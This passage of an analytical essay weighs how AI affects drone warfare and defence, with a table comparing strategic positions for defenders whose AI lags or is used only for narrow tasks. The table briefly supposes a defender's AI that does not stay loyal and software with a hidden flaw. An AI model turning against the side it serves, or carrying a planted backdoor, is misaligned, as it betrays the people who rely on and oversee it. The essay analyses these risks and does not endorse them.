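In some decisions, extra intelligence doesn't help the attacker. In the earlier example, the guard team chose its post at random, which made the expected loss the same wherever the attacker struck. A superhuman AI could therefore not do better by choosing its target more carefully. It would have to change the conditions, for instance by learning where the team was that day.

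### What each position predicts

The positions imply different outcomes for a defender whose AI is a year behind the attacker's, and for a defender who has sound AI but uses it only for narrow tasks such as tracking and aiming.

| Position | AI one year behind | Sound AI, narrow tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Material strength decides | Holds if it has clearly more drones, interceptors and factories | Holds on the same condition |
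| The better AI decides | May hold at today's pace of progress; loses if progress speeds up greatly | Does well at first, then loses to tricks its systems don't recognise |
| Trust decides | Holds only if its AI stays loyal | Holds, unless someone has hidden a flaw in the software |
| Human approval is the bottleneck | Large simultaneous attacks overwhelm it | The same, unless people approve areas and times in advance |
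| Networks are the weak point | Loses coordination early, and perhaps control of some weapons | Keeps fighting site by site if its weapons work offline |
| Narrow AI is good enough | The lost year hardly matters for aiming | Blunts the attack if it has enough interceptors |

Ukraine's experience gives some support to the case for narrow AI, since simple software already helps destroy real drones. But the attackers there are people, who need months to change an engine or an airframe, so the defenders usually have time to respond. The case for narrow AI is strongest against slow, cheap drones the defenders have seen before. Against an attacker that kept producing new designs, the defenders would also need a general AI good enough to help them keep up, and they would have to trust it enough to use what it designed.
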